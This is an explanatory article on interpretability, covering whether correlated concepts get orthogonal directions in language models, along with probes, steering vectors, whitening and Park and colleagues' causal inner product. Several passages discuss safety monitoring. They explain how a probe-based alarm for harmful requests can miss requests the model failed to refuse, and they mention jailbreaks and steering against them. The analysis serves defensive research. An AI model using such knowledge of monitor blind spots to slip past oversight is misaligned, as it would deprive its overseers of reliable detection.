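# Should statistically correlated human concepts occupy independent directions inside a model?

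## Concepts as directions, and the problem that correlation poses

Interpretability research studies what trained neural networks compute and how. One working idea in the field is that a network represents a human concept, such as a text's language, sentiment or harmfulness, as a direction in a space of numbers. Researchers use these directions to detect concepts inside a language model and to strengthen or weaken them. They often expect distinct concepts to have perpendicular directions, which would let them read or change each concept independently. But many of the concepts people care about are correlated. Toxic text is usually negative in sentiment, and safety training links harmful requests to refusals. Researchers disagree about whether the directions for such pairs should be perpendicular.

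### Activations, angles and correlations

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A series of layers then updates each list, mixing in information from the surrounding tokens, and the model uses the final version to predict the next token. The list at one layer for one token position is called an activation, and it often has more than a thousand entries. An activation is a vector, an arrow in a space with one dimension per entry, but two dimensions are enough to show most of what follows.

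To read an activation along a direction, an analyst takes their dot product by multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. For the activation (2, 1) and the direction (0.6, 0.8), this gives 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Because this direction has length 1, the result is how far the activation extends along it. Dividing a dot product by the lengths of both vectors gives the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at a right angle (orthogonal vectors) and −1 for vectors that point opposite ways. The dot product is the ordinary (Euclidean) example of an inner product, a rule that turns two vectors into a number and so defines lengths and angles. Two vectors can be orthogonal under one inner product but not under another.

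Covariance and correlation describe how two quantities vary together across a collection of texts. Suppose every text has a number for each of two concepts. To compute the covariance, we subtract each concept's average from its numbers, multiply the two results for each text, and average the products. The correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, which measure how far each concept's numbers spread around their average. It lies between −1 and 1.

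The correlation between two concepts in a set of texts need not equal the cosine between their directions in a model, though the two are easy to confuse because they share a formula. The correlation is the cosine between two lists with one entry per text, after each list's average is subtracted. The cosine between the concept directions compares lists with one entry per coordinate of the model's activation.

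### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea of concepts as directions grew out of arithmetic on word vectors. *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (Mikolov, Yih and Zweig, 2013) found that in the word vectors learned by a recurrent neural network, an older type of language model, a relation such as male to female corresponded to a roughly constant offset. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gave a vector very close to that for "queen". On 8,000 grammatical analogies such as "see is to saw as return is to what?", the vectors with the most dimensions gave the right word 39.6% of the time, compared with a small fraction of a percent for guessing.

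*Fair is Better than Sensational* (Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, 2019) pointed out that the standard code for analogies like this one forbids the program to return any of the words in the question. Without that ban, accuracy on a widely used analogy test fell from 0.74 to 0.21, mostly because the nearest word was the second term, giving "man is to king as woman is to king". The offsets are real regularities, but weaker than the famous example suggests. Accuracy also depends on the test. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) cites one set of word vectors with a reported accuracy of 75% on one group of analogies and under 30% on a larger benchmark.

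Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, put the idea in the general form that most later work uses. Each concept (often called a "feature") has a fixed direction, the input sets a weight for each concept, and the activation is the sum of the weighted directions. For two concepts with directions u and v and weights a and b, the activation is au + bv. The weights can depend on the text in very complicated ways, and only the step from weights to activation has to be linear. Elhage and colleagues expect this format because linear operations make up the vast majority of a network's computation. They also argue that a model can hold more concepts than it has dimensions by using nearly orthogonal directions, which they call superposition.

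The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues searched for the phrase and found three papers before 2022, all using it in other senses, then 11 in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. Much of this literature assumes the hypothesis to justify using linear tools, rather than testing it.

Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguished two claims that had gone by the same name. The strong claim is that all the features a network uses are linear directions, and the weak claim is that some are. Smith thought the weak claim was well supported and the strong one speculative. The essay mainly criticized the strong claim when combined with a further assumption, that each direction has a single meaning people can understand. Smith later commented that the title should have said outright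 that this combination is wrong.

Days of the week and months of the year are counterexamples to the strong form. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange each set in a circle. By intervening on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they found evidence that these models use them for calendar arithmetic. A circle takes up two dimensions, so no single direction represents the day of the week. Engels and colleagues accept that their features are still linear in the looser sense that each circle lies in a plane.

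This and similar cases show that the strong form is false. The weak form has many confirmed instances, but Lee and colleagues object that it is almost impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample is not one of the "some" concepts it covers. They propose testing one concept at a time, in a specified model, layer and set of texts. A model trained on records of the board game Othello shows how much these choices matter. Researchers first tried linear readouts that classified discs as black or white, which were right only 62 to 75% of the time. Accuracy reached 99% when the readouts instead classified discs as the player's own or the opponent's, so the model's information about the board was linear under this second description.

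Neither form of the hypothesis mentions angles. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, observe that none of its usual versions needs an inner product, although the cosines that researchers offer as evidence do. People expect right angles because they want to change one feature without affecting another. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, explains that this is possible if the dot product of the two feature directions is zero, and that otherwise changing one feature changes the other. Braun treats this independence as an ideal that models rarely meet in full. One of the thesis's examples of failure is the word-vector sum in which "doctor" minus "man" plus "woman" comes out as "nurse". That example is weak, because Nissim and colleagues got "doctor" back from such queries once the code allowed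 that answer. A stronger example is that steering a language model towards positive sentiment also made it refuse fewer harmful requests.

### Probes, steering vectors and difference in means

A linear probe is a vector that an analyst fits to labelled texts so that its dot product with an activation predicts the label. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* to study what information each layer of a network makes available. A successful probe shows that the information can be read from the activations, but this is not evidence that the model uses it.

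Analysts add a steering vector to a model's activations while it generates text, to change its behaviour. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) prompted Qwen3-8B to argue that it was better than its rivals. When they added a vector for honesty about one's limits, the model began by offering to describe its capabilities and limitations, and when they subtracted it, the model called itself "the ultimate genius".

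Difference in means is a simple method for finding a concept's direction. It averages the activations over texts that have the concept, then subtracts the average over texts that lack it. Scherbakov and colleagues did this in six models for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts relevant to AI safety, using 1,000 machine-written stories for each side of each pair. They insist that the direction depends on both concepts in the pair, so honesty as opposed to deception may well give a different vector from honesty as opposed to flattery.

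Scherbakov and colleagues use each vector both to read and to steer. This common practice assumes a choice of inner product, which is needed to convert a steering vector into a probe or the reverse. As Yao and colleagues explain, a steering vector is a displacement from one activation to another, while a probe is a rule for measuring activations, and the two change in different ways when the model's activations are rewritten in new coordinates.

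### Two concepts that usually agree

Suppose concepts A and B each have the value +1 in half of the texts and −1 in the other half, and the two values agree in 80% of texts. Both concepts have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so their correlation is the average of their product, 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. The model's activation is a vector with two entries, au + bv, where a and b are the values of A and B, and u and v are their directions.

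In case 1, the directions u = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1) are orthogonal. In case 2, u is still (1, 0), but v is (0.6, 0.8), which also has length 1. The cosine between u and v is now 0.6, an angle of about 53 degrees.

| A | B | Share of texts | Activation in case 1 | Activation in case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 40% | (1, 1) | (1.6, 0.8) |
| +1 | −1 | 10% | (1, −1) | (0.4, −0.8) |
| −1 | +1 | 10% | (−1, 1) | (−0.4, 0.8) |
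| −1 | −1 | 40% | (−1, −1) | (−1.6, −0.8) |

The two cases have the same texts and the same correlation, but different models. Correlated concepts can therefore have orthogonal directions, as in case 1. The cosine matches the correlation in case 2 only because we chose the example that way, and any other angle would have been possible. Reading along u gives the first entry of the activation. In case 1 that entry is a, the value of A. In case 2 it is a + 0.6b, so for a text with A = +1 the reading is 1.6 if B is present and 0.4 if it is not.

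For people who monitor and control models, the most important texts are the 20% in which one concept appears without the other. Let A stand for a harmful request and B for a refusal. In case 2, an alarm that goes off when the reading along u passes 1 will catch four fifths of the harmful requests and miss exactly those that the model did not refuse. Lowering the threshold to 0 fixes the alarm in this example, but 0.4 is a small margin in a real model, where everything else in the text adds noise. Correlation also makes control harder. Adding one unit of u in case 2 raises the reading along v by 0.6, so if later layers read B along v, changing A also changes B. Steering can sometimes avoid such side effects. Scherbakov and colleagues studied jailbreaks, which are prompts built to defeat a model's safety training, and steered against the shifts that the attacks caused along safety-related directions.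 This suppressed harmful outputs without making the models refuse more harmless requests.

### Three separate disputes

Whether correlated concepts should have independent directions is partly a question of fact, partly one of method and partly one of design. The factual question is whether trained models give correlated concepts orthogonal directions. Researchers can measure this, but the result depends on how they estimate the directions and which inner product they use.

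The question of method is whether analysts should assume orthogonality, or impose it where they do not find it. Imposing it usually means subtracting from one direction its component along the other. In case 2, subtracting 0.6u from v leaves (0, 0.8), which is orthogonal to u but is no longer the direction in which the model stores B.

The design question is whether training should push correlated concepts apart. A developer might want harmfulness and refusal on separate directions in order to correct one without disturbing the other. But Braun suggests that some overlap may be inherent in the concepts, as with sentiment and toxicity, and a model that separated them completely might lose something true about the world. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. If a model stores its concepts as in case 2, an analyst who assumes case 1 will misread it, regardless of what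 training should have produced.

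## Five meanings of "independent"

People who disagree about whether two concepts are independent may mean different things by "independent". Five meanings matter for concept directions, and two concepts can be independent in some of these senses but not in others. In the table, A is again a harmful request and B is a refusal.

| Meaning | What it describes | Condition | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
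| Statistical independence | Two concepts in a set of texts | The value of one gives no information about the value of the other | No | No |
| Causal separability | Two concepts | Every combination of their values makes sense | Yes | Yes |
| Linear independence | Two directions | Neither is a multiple of the other | Yes | Yes |
| Orthogonality | Two directions and an inner product | Their inner product is 0 | Yes (Euclidean) | No (Euclidean) |
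| Independence under intervention | Two concepts in a model | Changing one leaves the model's use of the other unchanged | Depends on later layers | Depends on later layers |

### What texts contain and what makes sense

If two concepts are statistically independent, the share of texts that contain both equals the product of their separate shares. A and B each appear in half of the texts, so they would appear together in 25% if they were independent, but they appear together in 40%. Independence is a stronger condition than zero correlation, although the two are equivalent for concepts with only two values. The same concepts can be independent in one collection of texts and dependent in another.

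Causal separability does not depend on how often the values of two concepts occur together. Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, call two concepts causally separable if every combination of their values is well defined, so that each can vary while the other stays fixed. Language and gender qualify, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. Suppose that half of a corpus is French, that 80% of the French texts are about men and that 80% of the English texts are about women. With A as French and B as male, these are the proportions of the running example, and the correlation is 0.6. The concepts are still separable, because "reine" is a valid word even if it is rare. Park and colleagues allow for such correlations in natural text. For a theorem about inner products, they assume only that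 separable concepts are independent among words picked at random from the model's vocabulary.

English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not causally separable. One concept has the values English and French, the other English and Russian, and of the four combinations only English with English makes sense. Concepts like these cannot be statistically independent either. If 10% of the words in a corpus are French and 5% are Russian, independence would require 0.5% to be both. Their directions are also likely to overlap. Suppose a model stores English, French and Russian along three orthogonal directions of length 1. The English-to-French and English-to-Russian vectors both subtract the English direction, and the cosine between them is 0.5. They are still linearly independent, so linear independence does not imply causal separability.

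Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022) explain in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* that if concepts are statistically independent, any values that occur separately can also occur together. Every combination can also be possible when concepts are correlated. For example, cows in photographs are usually on grass, but a cow on sand is still possible.

Confusing the two conditions has caused practical problems. Many methods for learning separate codes for the factors behind an image, such as shape and colour, assumed that the factors were statistically independent. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) points out that when the factors are correlated, this assumption can work against learning separate codes. A model that had separate codes and treated them as independent would produce rare combinations too often, and so fit the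 data worse. Roth and colleagues required only that every pair of values be possible, and raised a standard score for separation by up to 61% over earlier methods.

Joy and sadness are a harder case, because the answer depends on how the analyst defines them. If they are two ends of one scale, they are a single concept, and the sadness direction is the joy direction reversed. If each can be present or absent, all four combinations are possible: a wedding speech that recalls a dead parent has both, and a bus timetable has neither. Even the sign of the correlation then depends on the corpus. Suppose that of 100 texts, 80 are neutral, 9 are only joyful, 9 are only sad and 2 are both. The correlation between joy and sadness is about −0.82 among the 20 emotional texts but about +0.08 among all 100, because the neutral texts lack both. An analyst who wants the angle between the two directions to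 match their correlation therefore has to choose a corpus first.

### Right angles and statistical independence

Readings along orthogonal directions can be statistically dependent. In Case 1, for example, the readings along u and v are the values of A and B, which have a correlation of 0.6. Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, prove more generally that for activations of length 1 in three or more dimensions, orthogonality of two directions neither implies nor follows from statistical independence of the readings along them.

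Their uniform sphere example shows that orthogonal readings can be uncorrelated without being independent. An activation is equally likely to be at any point on the sphere's surface. The readings along two perpendicular axes are two of its coordinates, and by symmetry their correlation is zero. But the squares of all the coordinates must add up to 1, so knowing one reading limits the other. If the first coordinate is 0.9, for example, the second can be no larger than about 0.44 in size.

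Conversely, readings can be independent along directions that are not orthogonal. Teneggi and Sulam show this with another set of points on the sphere, but a simpler example works if the lengths of activations can vary. Take the activations (1, 0.5), (1, −2), (−1, 2) and (−1, −0.5), all equally common. Their readings are 1, 1, −1 and −1 along (1, 0), and 1, −1, 1 and −1 along (0.6, 0.8). Each combination occurs equally often, so the readings are independent, although the cosine between the two directions is 0.6. Teneggi and Sulam conclude that a classifier's output direction being orthogonal to a concept's direction does not show that the output is unrelated to the concept, so they test for statistical dependence instead.

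A measured right angle is also weaker evidence of separation than it may appear, because even random vectors are nearly orthogonal in spaces with many dimensions, as Lee and colleagues note. The cosine between two random directions is typically about 1 divided by the square root of the number of dimensions in size, or 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions. A cosine of 0.02 between two concept directions in such a model is therefore about what chance would give. The angle can also vary between layers. *ORBIT* (2026), which steers several attributes of a model's behaviour at once, reports that the same pair of attributes ranged from nearly orthogonal to strongly opposed at different depths.

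### Reading overlapping directions separately

In case 2, reading along u gives a + 0.6b, which mixes A with B. This cross-talk comes from the choice of probe, so an analyst can avoid it without changing the model by reading A with a probe orthogonal to v, B's direction. The vector (1, −0.75) works because its dot product is 1 with u and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 with v. For B, the vector (0, 1.25) has dot product 0 with u and 1 with v. A text with A = +1 and B = −1 has the activation (0.4, −0.8), and the two probes correctly give 0.4 + 0.6 = 1 and −1. They also give the correct values for the other three kinds of text.

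Such probes exist if and only if the two directions are linearly independent, and the directions don't have to be orthogonal. Three directions in a plane can't be linearly independent, even if no two of them are parallel. For example, if a third concept had the direction (0, 1), then v would equal 0.6 times u plus 0.8 times that direction, and no probe could tell B from a mixture of the other two concepts.

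The two readings also serve as new coordinates for the activation. In these coordinates, every activation in case 2 becomes (a, b), as in case 1. A reversible linear change of coordinates preserves linear independence but generally doesn't preserve angles. Any two linearly independent directions are therefore orthogonal under some inner product. For u and v, we can compute one such inner product by applying both probes to each vector, multiplying the two readings for A, multiplying the two readings for B, and adding the products. This gives 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0. Calling two concepts orthogonal without naming the inner product therefore means little more than that their directions are not parallel. Training does not determine which inner product to use either. Park and colleagues show that one can change the coordinates of a language model's word vectors, compensate in the vectors for the preceding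 text, and leave every output probability the same. Yao and colleagues accordingly treat the linear representation hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same.

Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, found something close to case 2 in sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a long list. They trained autoencoders on activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model. An autoencoder reads an activation with one set of vectors and rebuilds it with another. When they forced the two sets to match and allowed no other adjustments, features that were often strongly active together moved towards right angles. When they let the sets differ, many of these features had overlapping rebuilding directions, but the vector that read one feature had a dot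 product near zero with the direction that rebuilt the other. The separation was only approximate because the ideal probe for a feature depends on which others are active. An analyst who finds orthogonal directions with an autoencoder should therefore ask whether they come from the language model or from the autoencoder's constraints.

Costa and Tolooshams also argue that overlap between two directions matters only to the extent that texts activate both features together. Their measure of interference multiplies the cosine between the directions by how often both features are active and by the average product of their strengths when they are. Suppose the directions for joy and sadness have a cosine of −0.5, but both are active in only 2% of texts, each with strength 1. The interference is −0.01. A pair with a cosine of 0.05 that is active together in half of the texts, at the same strengths,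 has a larger interference of 0.025. But the average understates the effect in the 2% of texts where joy and sadness are both active, where the interference is −0.5. Steering can also produce combinations that texts rarely contain, for instance by adding joy to a eulogy.

### The price of separate reading

Separate probes amplify the noise in real activations. If each entry of the activation has independent noise with variance σ², a probe of length L gives a reading with noise variance L²σ². Both probes in case 2 have length 1.25, so they multiply the variance by 1.56. For two directions of length 1 with cosine c, the factor is 1/(1 − c²), which is about 5.3 for a cosine of 0.9 and about 50 for 0.99.

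The same calculation appears in ordinary regression. The university course notes *Orthogonality and correlation* give the covariance of least-squares estimates as σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹. Here, the columns of X would be u and v. If they are orthogonal, the errors of the two estimates are uncorrelated. In case 2 the errors have a correlation of −0.6, so noise that raises the reading of A tends to lower the reading of B.

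Whether the separate probe's extra noise is acceptable depends on which texts matter. In the earlier example of an alarm for harmful requests, the threshold is 0 and each entry has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.4. Along u, harmful requests score 1.6 on average if the model refused them and 0.4 if it did not, which puts them four standard deviations and one standard deviation above the threshold, respectively. On the separate probe (1, −0.75), they score 1 on average in both cases, with a noise standard deviation of 0.5, so the average is always two standard deviations above the threshold. The alarm along u therefore misses about 16% of the harmful requests that the model failed to refuse and almost none of those it refused, while the separate probe misses about 2% of each. The separate probe is usually the better choice for a monitor, because the refused requests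 have already done less harm.

The trade gets worse as the directions approach each other. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that different features can have almost parallel directions, and that a feature's direction can be almost orthogonal to the probe that reads it. With a cosine of 0.99, the probe for A would have a length of about 7.1 and be about 82 degrees from u. The paper also proves that these arrangements are impossible if all directions and probes must have lengths near 1, so different features then need nearly orthogonal directions. Orthogonality is therefore a sensible goal when noise is large, even though exact arithmetic does not require it.

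### Changing one concept and not the other

Independence under intervention means that changing a model's activations along one concept's direction leaves the other concept the same. The right angles that Braun treats as an ideal are neither necessary nor sufficient for this, even in a purely linear model, because the effect depends on how later layers read the other concept. Suppose they read B with a vector q. Adding one unit of u then changes their reading by the dot product of q and u, regardless of v. In case 2 the change is 0.6 if q is v, but 0 if q is (0, 1.25). In case 1 the change is 0 if q is (0, 1), but 0.5 if q is (0.5, 1). A vector like (0.5, 1) can be useful when A and B are correlated and the activation is noisy, because A is then evidence about B and the best linear estimate of B gives some weight to both.

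It is sufficient under stricter conditions. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) shows that a model's original weights and an update to them do not interfere if they respond to orthogonal sets of input directions. Each then gives zero for the part of the input that the other uses. This argument covers a single linear step, but language models also contain nonlinear ones. For example, a later layer might add two readings and output the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If the first reading is −3, moving the second between −1 and 1 does not change the output, but if the first is 3, it does. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) found that orthogonal directions in language models can still affect each other in later layers.

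Near-orthogonality can still help. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, derive an upper limit on the average error after an intervention, and this limit shrinks as the squared cosines between features shrink. Their derivation assumes that the model reads each feature along its own direction, so it does not apply to separate probes like those in case 2. They also penalized overlap among the 65,536 directions of a sparse autoencoder, inserted it after layer 13 of the 26-layer language model Gemma 2 2B, and trained the language model to work with it. The penalty made it easier to swap one first name for another without disturbing the model's reasoning, and accuracy on school mathematics problems did not fall. First names are an easy test, though, because a mathematics problem rarely depends on them and they are not correlated in the way that toxicity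 and negative sentiment are.

In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested whether related concepts could be changed separately in Llama 2 7B. They looked for the part of an activation that held one attribute of a city, such as its continent, and replaced it with the corresponding part from another city. If Paris's continent is replaced with Tokyo's, the model should place Paris in Asia but still say that people there speak French. Their score averages how often the target attribute changes as intended and how often the other attributes stay the same. Across cities and four other kinds of entity, including verbs and occupations, the best method scored 60% on new entities and 66% on new prompts, compared with about 40% for replacing the entire activation. For cities, language and continent could vary separately, but none of the five supervised methods could separate country from language,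 or latitude from longitude.

This does not prove that Llama 2 7B stores country and language together. Huang and colleagues searched only at the last token of each name, and separate parts might exist elsewhere. The model might also work out a city's language from its country, in which case changing the country should change the language even if the two have separate directions. Harmfulness and refusal raise the same issue. A developer wants a model to become more likely to refuse a request when it comes to classify the request as harmful, but making the model refuse should not change that classification. The angle between two directions is the same in either order, so it cannot specify this one-way influence.

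## The causal inner product

Under an ordinary dot product, the angle between two concept directions depends on the choice of coordinates, which training does not determine. Park and colleagues proposed measuring angles with a causal inner product, under which causally separable concepts have orthogonal directions. The directions for language and gender, for example, should be at right angles even if the model's French training texts are mostly about men.

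### Angles that training leaves open

A language model computes the probability of each possible next token from two vectors. The context vector λ(x) is the final activation for the text so far, x, and the unembedding γ(y) is a fixed vector that the model has learned for each token y in its vocabulary. The dot product of the two is the token's score. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The probability of y after x is therefore proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)).

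Multiplying each unembedding by an invertible matrix A and each context vector by the inverse of A's transpose changes the coordinates but leaves every probability the same, because the two matrices cancel in every dot product. The training objective depends on these vectors only through the probabilities, so it has the same value for both versions of the model.

The angles do change. Suppose the unembedding differences for two concepts point along the directions from case 2, u = (1, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.8), and the context vector is (2, 1). Its dot product with both u and v is 2. Now let A have the rows (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25). Applying A leaves u unchanged and turns v into (0, 1), while applying its inverse transpose turns the context vector into (2, 2). Both dot products are still 2, but the cosine between the concept directions falls from 0.6 to 0.

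Yao and colleagues build a general argument on cases like this. Any claim about a model's geometry holds under some changes of coordinates and fails under others, and they want researchers to state which changes it holds under. (Mathematicians call a suitable set of such changes a group, and its effect on the vectors a group action.) Rotations, reflections and uniform scaling preserve the angles between directions, but an arbitrary invertible matrix may not. The set must include every change that the architecture allows without altering what the model computes. If one of those changes alters a cosine, that cosine is a property of the particular weights, not of the function the model computes.

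The allowed changes differ across a model. In an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, each token has a query vector and a key vector. These vectors affect the output only through the dot products of queries with keys. Stretching all the keys along one axis and shrinking the queries along it by the same factor leaves those products unchanged but changes the cosines between keys. Many models encode a token's position by rotating pairs of coordinates in the queries and keys. This reduces the allowed changes, but each pair can still be rescaled separately, which changes the cosines. None of these changes affect the residual stream, the running activation that every layer reads from and adds to, so this argument does not rule out comparing angles there.

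One of their examples is KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored keys according to the cosines between them. KeyDiff could discard different tokens for two sets of weights that compute the same function. Yao and colleagues suggest comparing two keys by the mean squared change in attention scores when one replaces the other. This measure is the same in all permitted coordinates.

Yao and colleagues accept that the angles in a trained model are facts about that model, but they argue that researchers must show an angle is stable across training runs before attributing it to anything more general. Even a stable angle might have no bearing on what the model does. A causal inner product is an attempt to relate angles to the model's behavior.

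### From word pairs to probes and steering vectors

Park and colleagues start with counterfactual pairs that differ in only one concept, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". If the differences γ("queen") − γ("king"), γ("woman") − γ("man") and so on are all positive multiples of one vector, that vector is the concept's unembedding direction.

This direction works as a probe. If the next token is either "king" or "queen", the log-odds of "queen" are the dot product of the context vector with γ("queen") − γ("king"), because the softmax denominators cancel, so they are a positive multiple of the reading along the gender direction. If French texts were mostly about men, a probe for French fitted to activations could use signs of maleness as evidence, but the unembedding direction for French would not, because it comes from pairs that differ only in language.

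Steering requires moving the context vector. Park and colleagues define this move with pairs of texts such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". The move from one text's context vector to the other's must make the target concept more likely and leave the probabilities of all separable concepts unchanged. If all such moves are positive multiples of one vector, that vector is the concept's context direction.

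The context direction for gender therefore has a positive dot product with the unembedding direction for gender, and a dot product of 0 with the unembedding direction of every concept separable from gender. Adding the context direction raises the odds of "queen" over "king" but does not change the odds of "roi" over "king". The zero dot product is between one concept's steering vector and another concept's probe, so it requires no choice of inner product and holds in all coordinates. In a purely linear model, it is also the condition for steering one concept without changing the other.

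In the example above, the context direction for A is (1, −0.75), which has dot product 1 with u and 0 with v. The same vector served earlier as the separate probe for A, when the model stored A and B along u and v and the analyst read them with other vectors. Here, the analyst uses those vectors to steer a model that reads the two concepts along u and v.

### Finding the inner product

Pairs of texts that differ in only one concept are hard to find. A causal inner product would let an analyst compute steering vectors from word pairs instead, which are easy to collect. Park and colleagues require a causal inner product to give 0 for the unembedding directions of any two causally separable concepts, so these directions are orthogonal by definition. An experiment can test whether a particular inner product meets this requirement.

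Any inner product of x and y can be written as x·My for some symmetric matrix M. Park and colleagues prove that if the inner product is causal, multiplying a concept's unembedding direction by M gives its context direction, up to a positive scale. By the definition of a causal inner product, M times the gender direction has dot product 0 with the unembedding direction of every concept separable from gender. If there are enough of those concepts, only one line has this property, and the context direction lies on it. In the example, M has the rows (1, −0.75) and (−0.75, 2.125), and multiplying u by M gives (1, −0.75), which matches the context direction.

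Having "enough" separable concepts is a strong condition. In a space with d dimensions, each concept needs d − 1 others that are separable from it, and the unembedding directions of all d concepts must be linearly independent. In LLaMA-2 7B, where d is 4,096, each concept needs 4,095 others. Park and colleagues assume that these exist, but consider it infeasible to estimate so many directions.

They find M by assuming that separable concepts are independent for a token drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary. More exactly, they assume that the token's readings along the two concepts' context directions are independent, although the proof needs only zero correlation.

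Let the columns of G be the unembedding directions of d mutually separable concepts, each scaled to length 1 under M. Because these directions are at right angles under M, GᵀMG is the identity matrix. The context directions are the columns of MG, so the covariances of their readings across the vocabulary are the entries of GᵀM Cov(γ) MG, where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembeddings. By the assumption, this matrix is diagonal. Combining the two conditions gives GᵀCov(γ)⁻¹G = D for some diagonal matrix D, so the d concepts are also orthogonal under the inverse covariance.

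The d entries of D remain free, and Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing them. They set D to the identity, which gives M = Cov(γ)⁻¹. Other choices would keep the right angles among the d concepts but change the angles between directions that mix several of them.

Using this inner product is the same as whitening the unembeddings and then taking ordinary dot products. Whitening linearly transforms the vectors so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

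### Tests on LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested the result on LLaMA-2 7B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. They used 27 concepts, each with 4 to 63 word pairs. Most concepts were grammatical, such as verb forms and plurals. Others included capitalization, four pairs of languages, countries and their capitals, and common words and their less common synonyms.

They first checked whether each concept had a consistent direction. For each word pair, they averaged the differences between the words in the concept's other pairs and measured how far the held-out pair's difference extended along that average. For 26 of the 27 concepts, the held-out pairs were much better aligned with this average than 100,000 random word pairs were. The exception was the thing-to-part concept, with pairs such as "bus" and "seats", perhaps because going from a thing to one of its parts is not a single change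 of meaning.

Under the estimated inner product, most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal. The clearest exceptions were pairs among the ten verb concepts and pairs among the four language concepts. Capitalization also overlapped with every language concept except French to Spanish. This makes sense because German capitalizes all nouns and English capitalizes more words than French or Spanish, whose rules are similar.

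The ordinary dot product also put most separable concepts at right angles in LLaMA-2, which surprised Park and colleagues. But it made the common-to-uncommon direction overlap with many concepts unrelated to word frequency, and it did not show the relation between the English-to-French direction and those for other language pairs that include French. In Gemma-2B, the ordinary dot product did not reflect meaning at all, while the causal one still did. Park and colleagues suggest this may be because Gemma uses the same vectors to read tokens and to predict them.

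The directions also worked on running text. The French-to-Spanish direction separated passages from the French and Spanish Wikipedias, and the male-to-female direction did not.

To steer the model, they multiplied each unembedding direction by Cov(γ)⁻¹ and added the result to context vectors for 15 phrases that "king" could complete. The gender vector raised the odds of "queen" over "king" without changing the odds of "King" over "king". Without steering, the model ranked "king" first and "queen" fourth after "Long live the". At half the maximum strength, "queen" came first, and at full strength, "king" was no longer in the top five. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the first choice at full strength was "woman", with "queen" second.

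### Whitening the two-concept example

Park and colleagues count each token in the vocabulary once, and the running example shows that this choice greatly affects the result. If we instead whiten the activations of the four kinds of text by their own covariance, with each kind weighted by how often it occurs, u and v have a cosine of −0.6 in both cases. In case 1, the covariance matrix has the rows (1, 0.6) and (0.6, 1), and its inverse gives u and v an inner product of −0.9375 and a squared length of 1.5625 each. In case 2, the covariance matrix has the rows (2.08, 0.96) and (0.96, 0.64), which gives the same cosine.

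| Texts used for whitening | Correlation of A and B | Cosine of u and v after whitening, case 1 | Cosine of u and v after whitening, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they occur | 0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| All four kinds equally common | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sign is negative because whitening shrinks directions in which the data vary a lot and stretches directions in which they vary little. Most texts have both concepts or neither, so the data vary most along u + v. Whitening therefore shrinks u + v and stretches u − v, which widens the angle between u and v to about 127 degrees.

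When two concepts account for all the variation in a two-dimensional activation, the cosine between their directions after whitening is the negative of the concepts' correlation, whatever the original angle between the directions. If joy and sadness were the only concepts in such a model, whitening on the 20 emotional texts from the earlier example would give their directions a cosine of about 0.82, making near-opposites look alike. Whitening on all 100 texts would give about −0.08.

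The same holds for words. If A is French and B is male, the two directions have a cosine of 0 in a vocabulary with equal numbers of words like "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". If an analyst weighted the words by their frequency in a corpus where French texts are mostly about men, the correlation would be 0.6 and the cosine −0.6. The orthogonality of language and gender therefore depends on counting every word equally, regardless of how often people use it.

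Park and colleagues checked their assumption by plotting the readings of all 32,000 tokens along pairs of context directions. The readings were uncorrelated for separable concepts and correlated for others. But the plots were not evidence independent of the measured angles, because with M = Cov(γ)⁻¹, the correlation between two such readings equals the cosine between the two concepts under the causal inner product.

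### Concepts inside other concepts

Many correlated concepts are not causally separable. For example, nothing can be a mammal without being an animal. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) extended the framework to such hierarchies in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. They whitened the unembeddings as before and represented each category by a vector with a definite length. Every animal word's dot product with the animal vector equals that vector's squared length.

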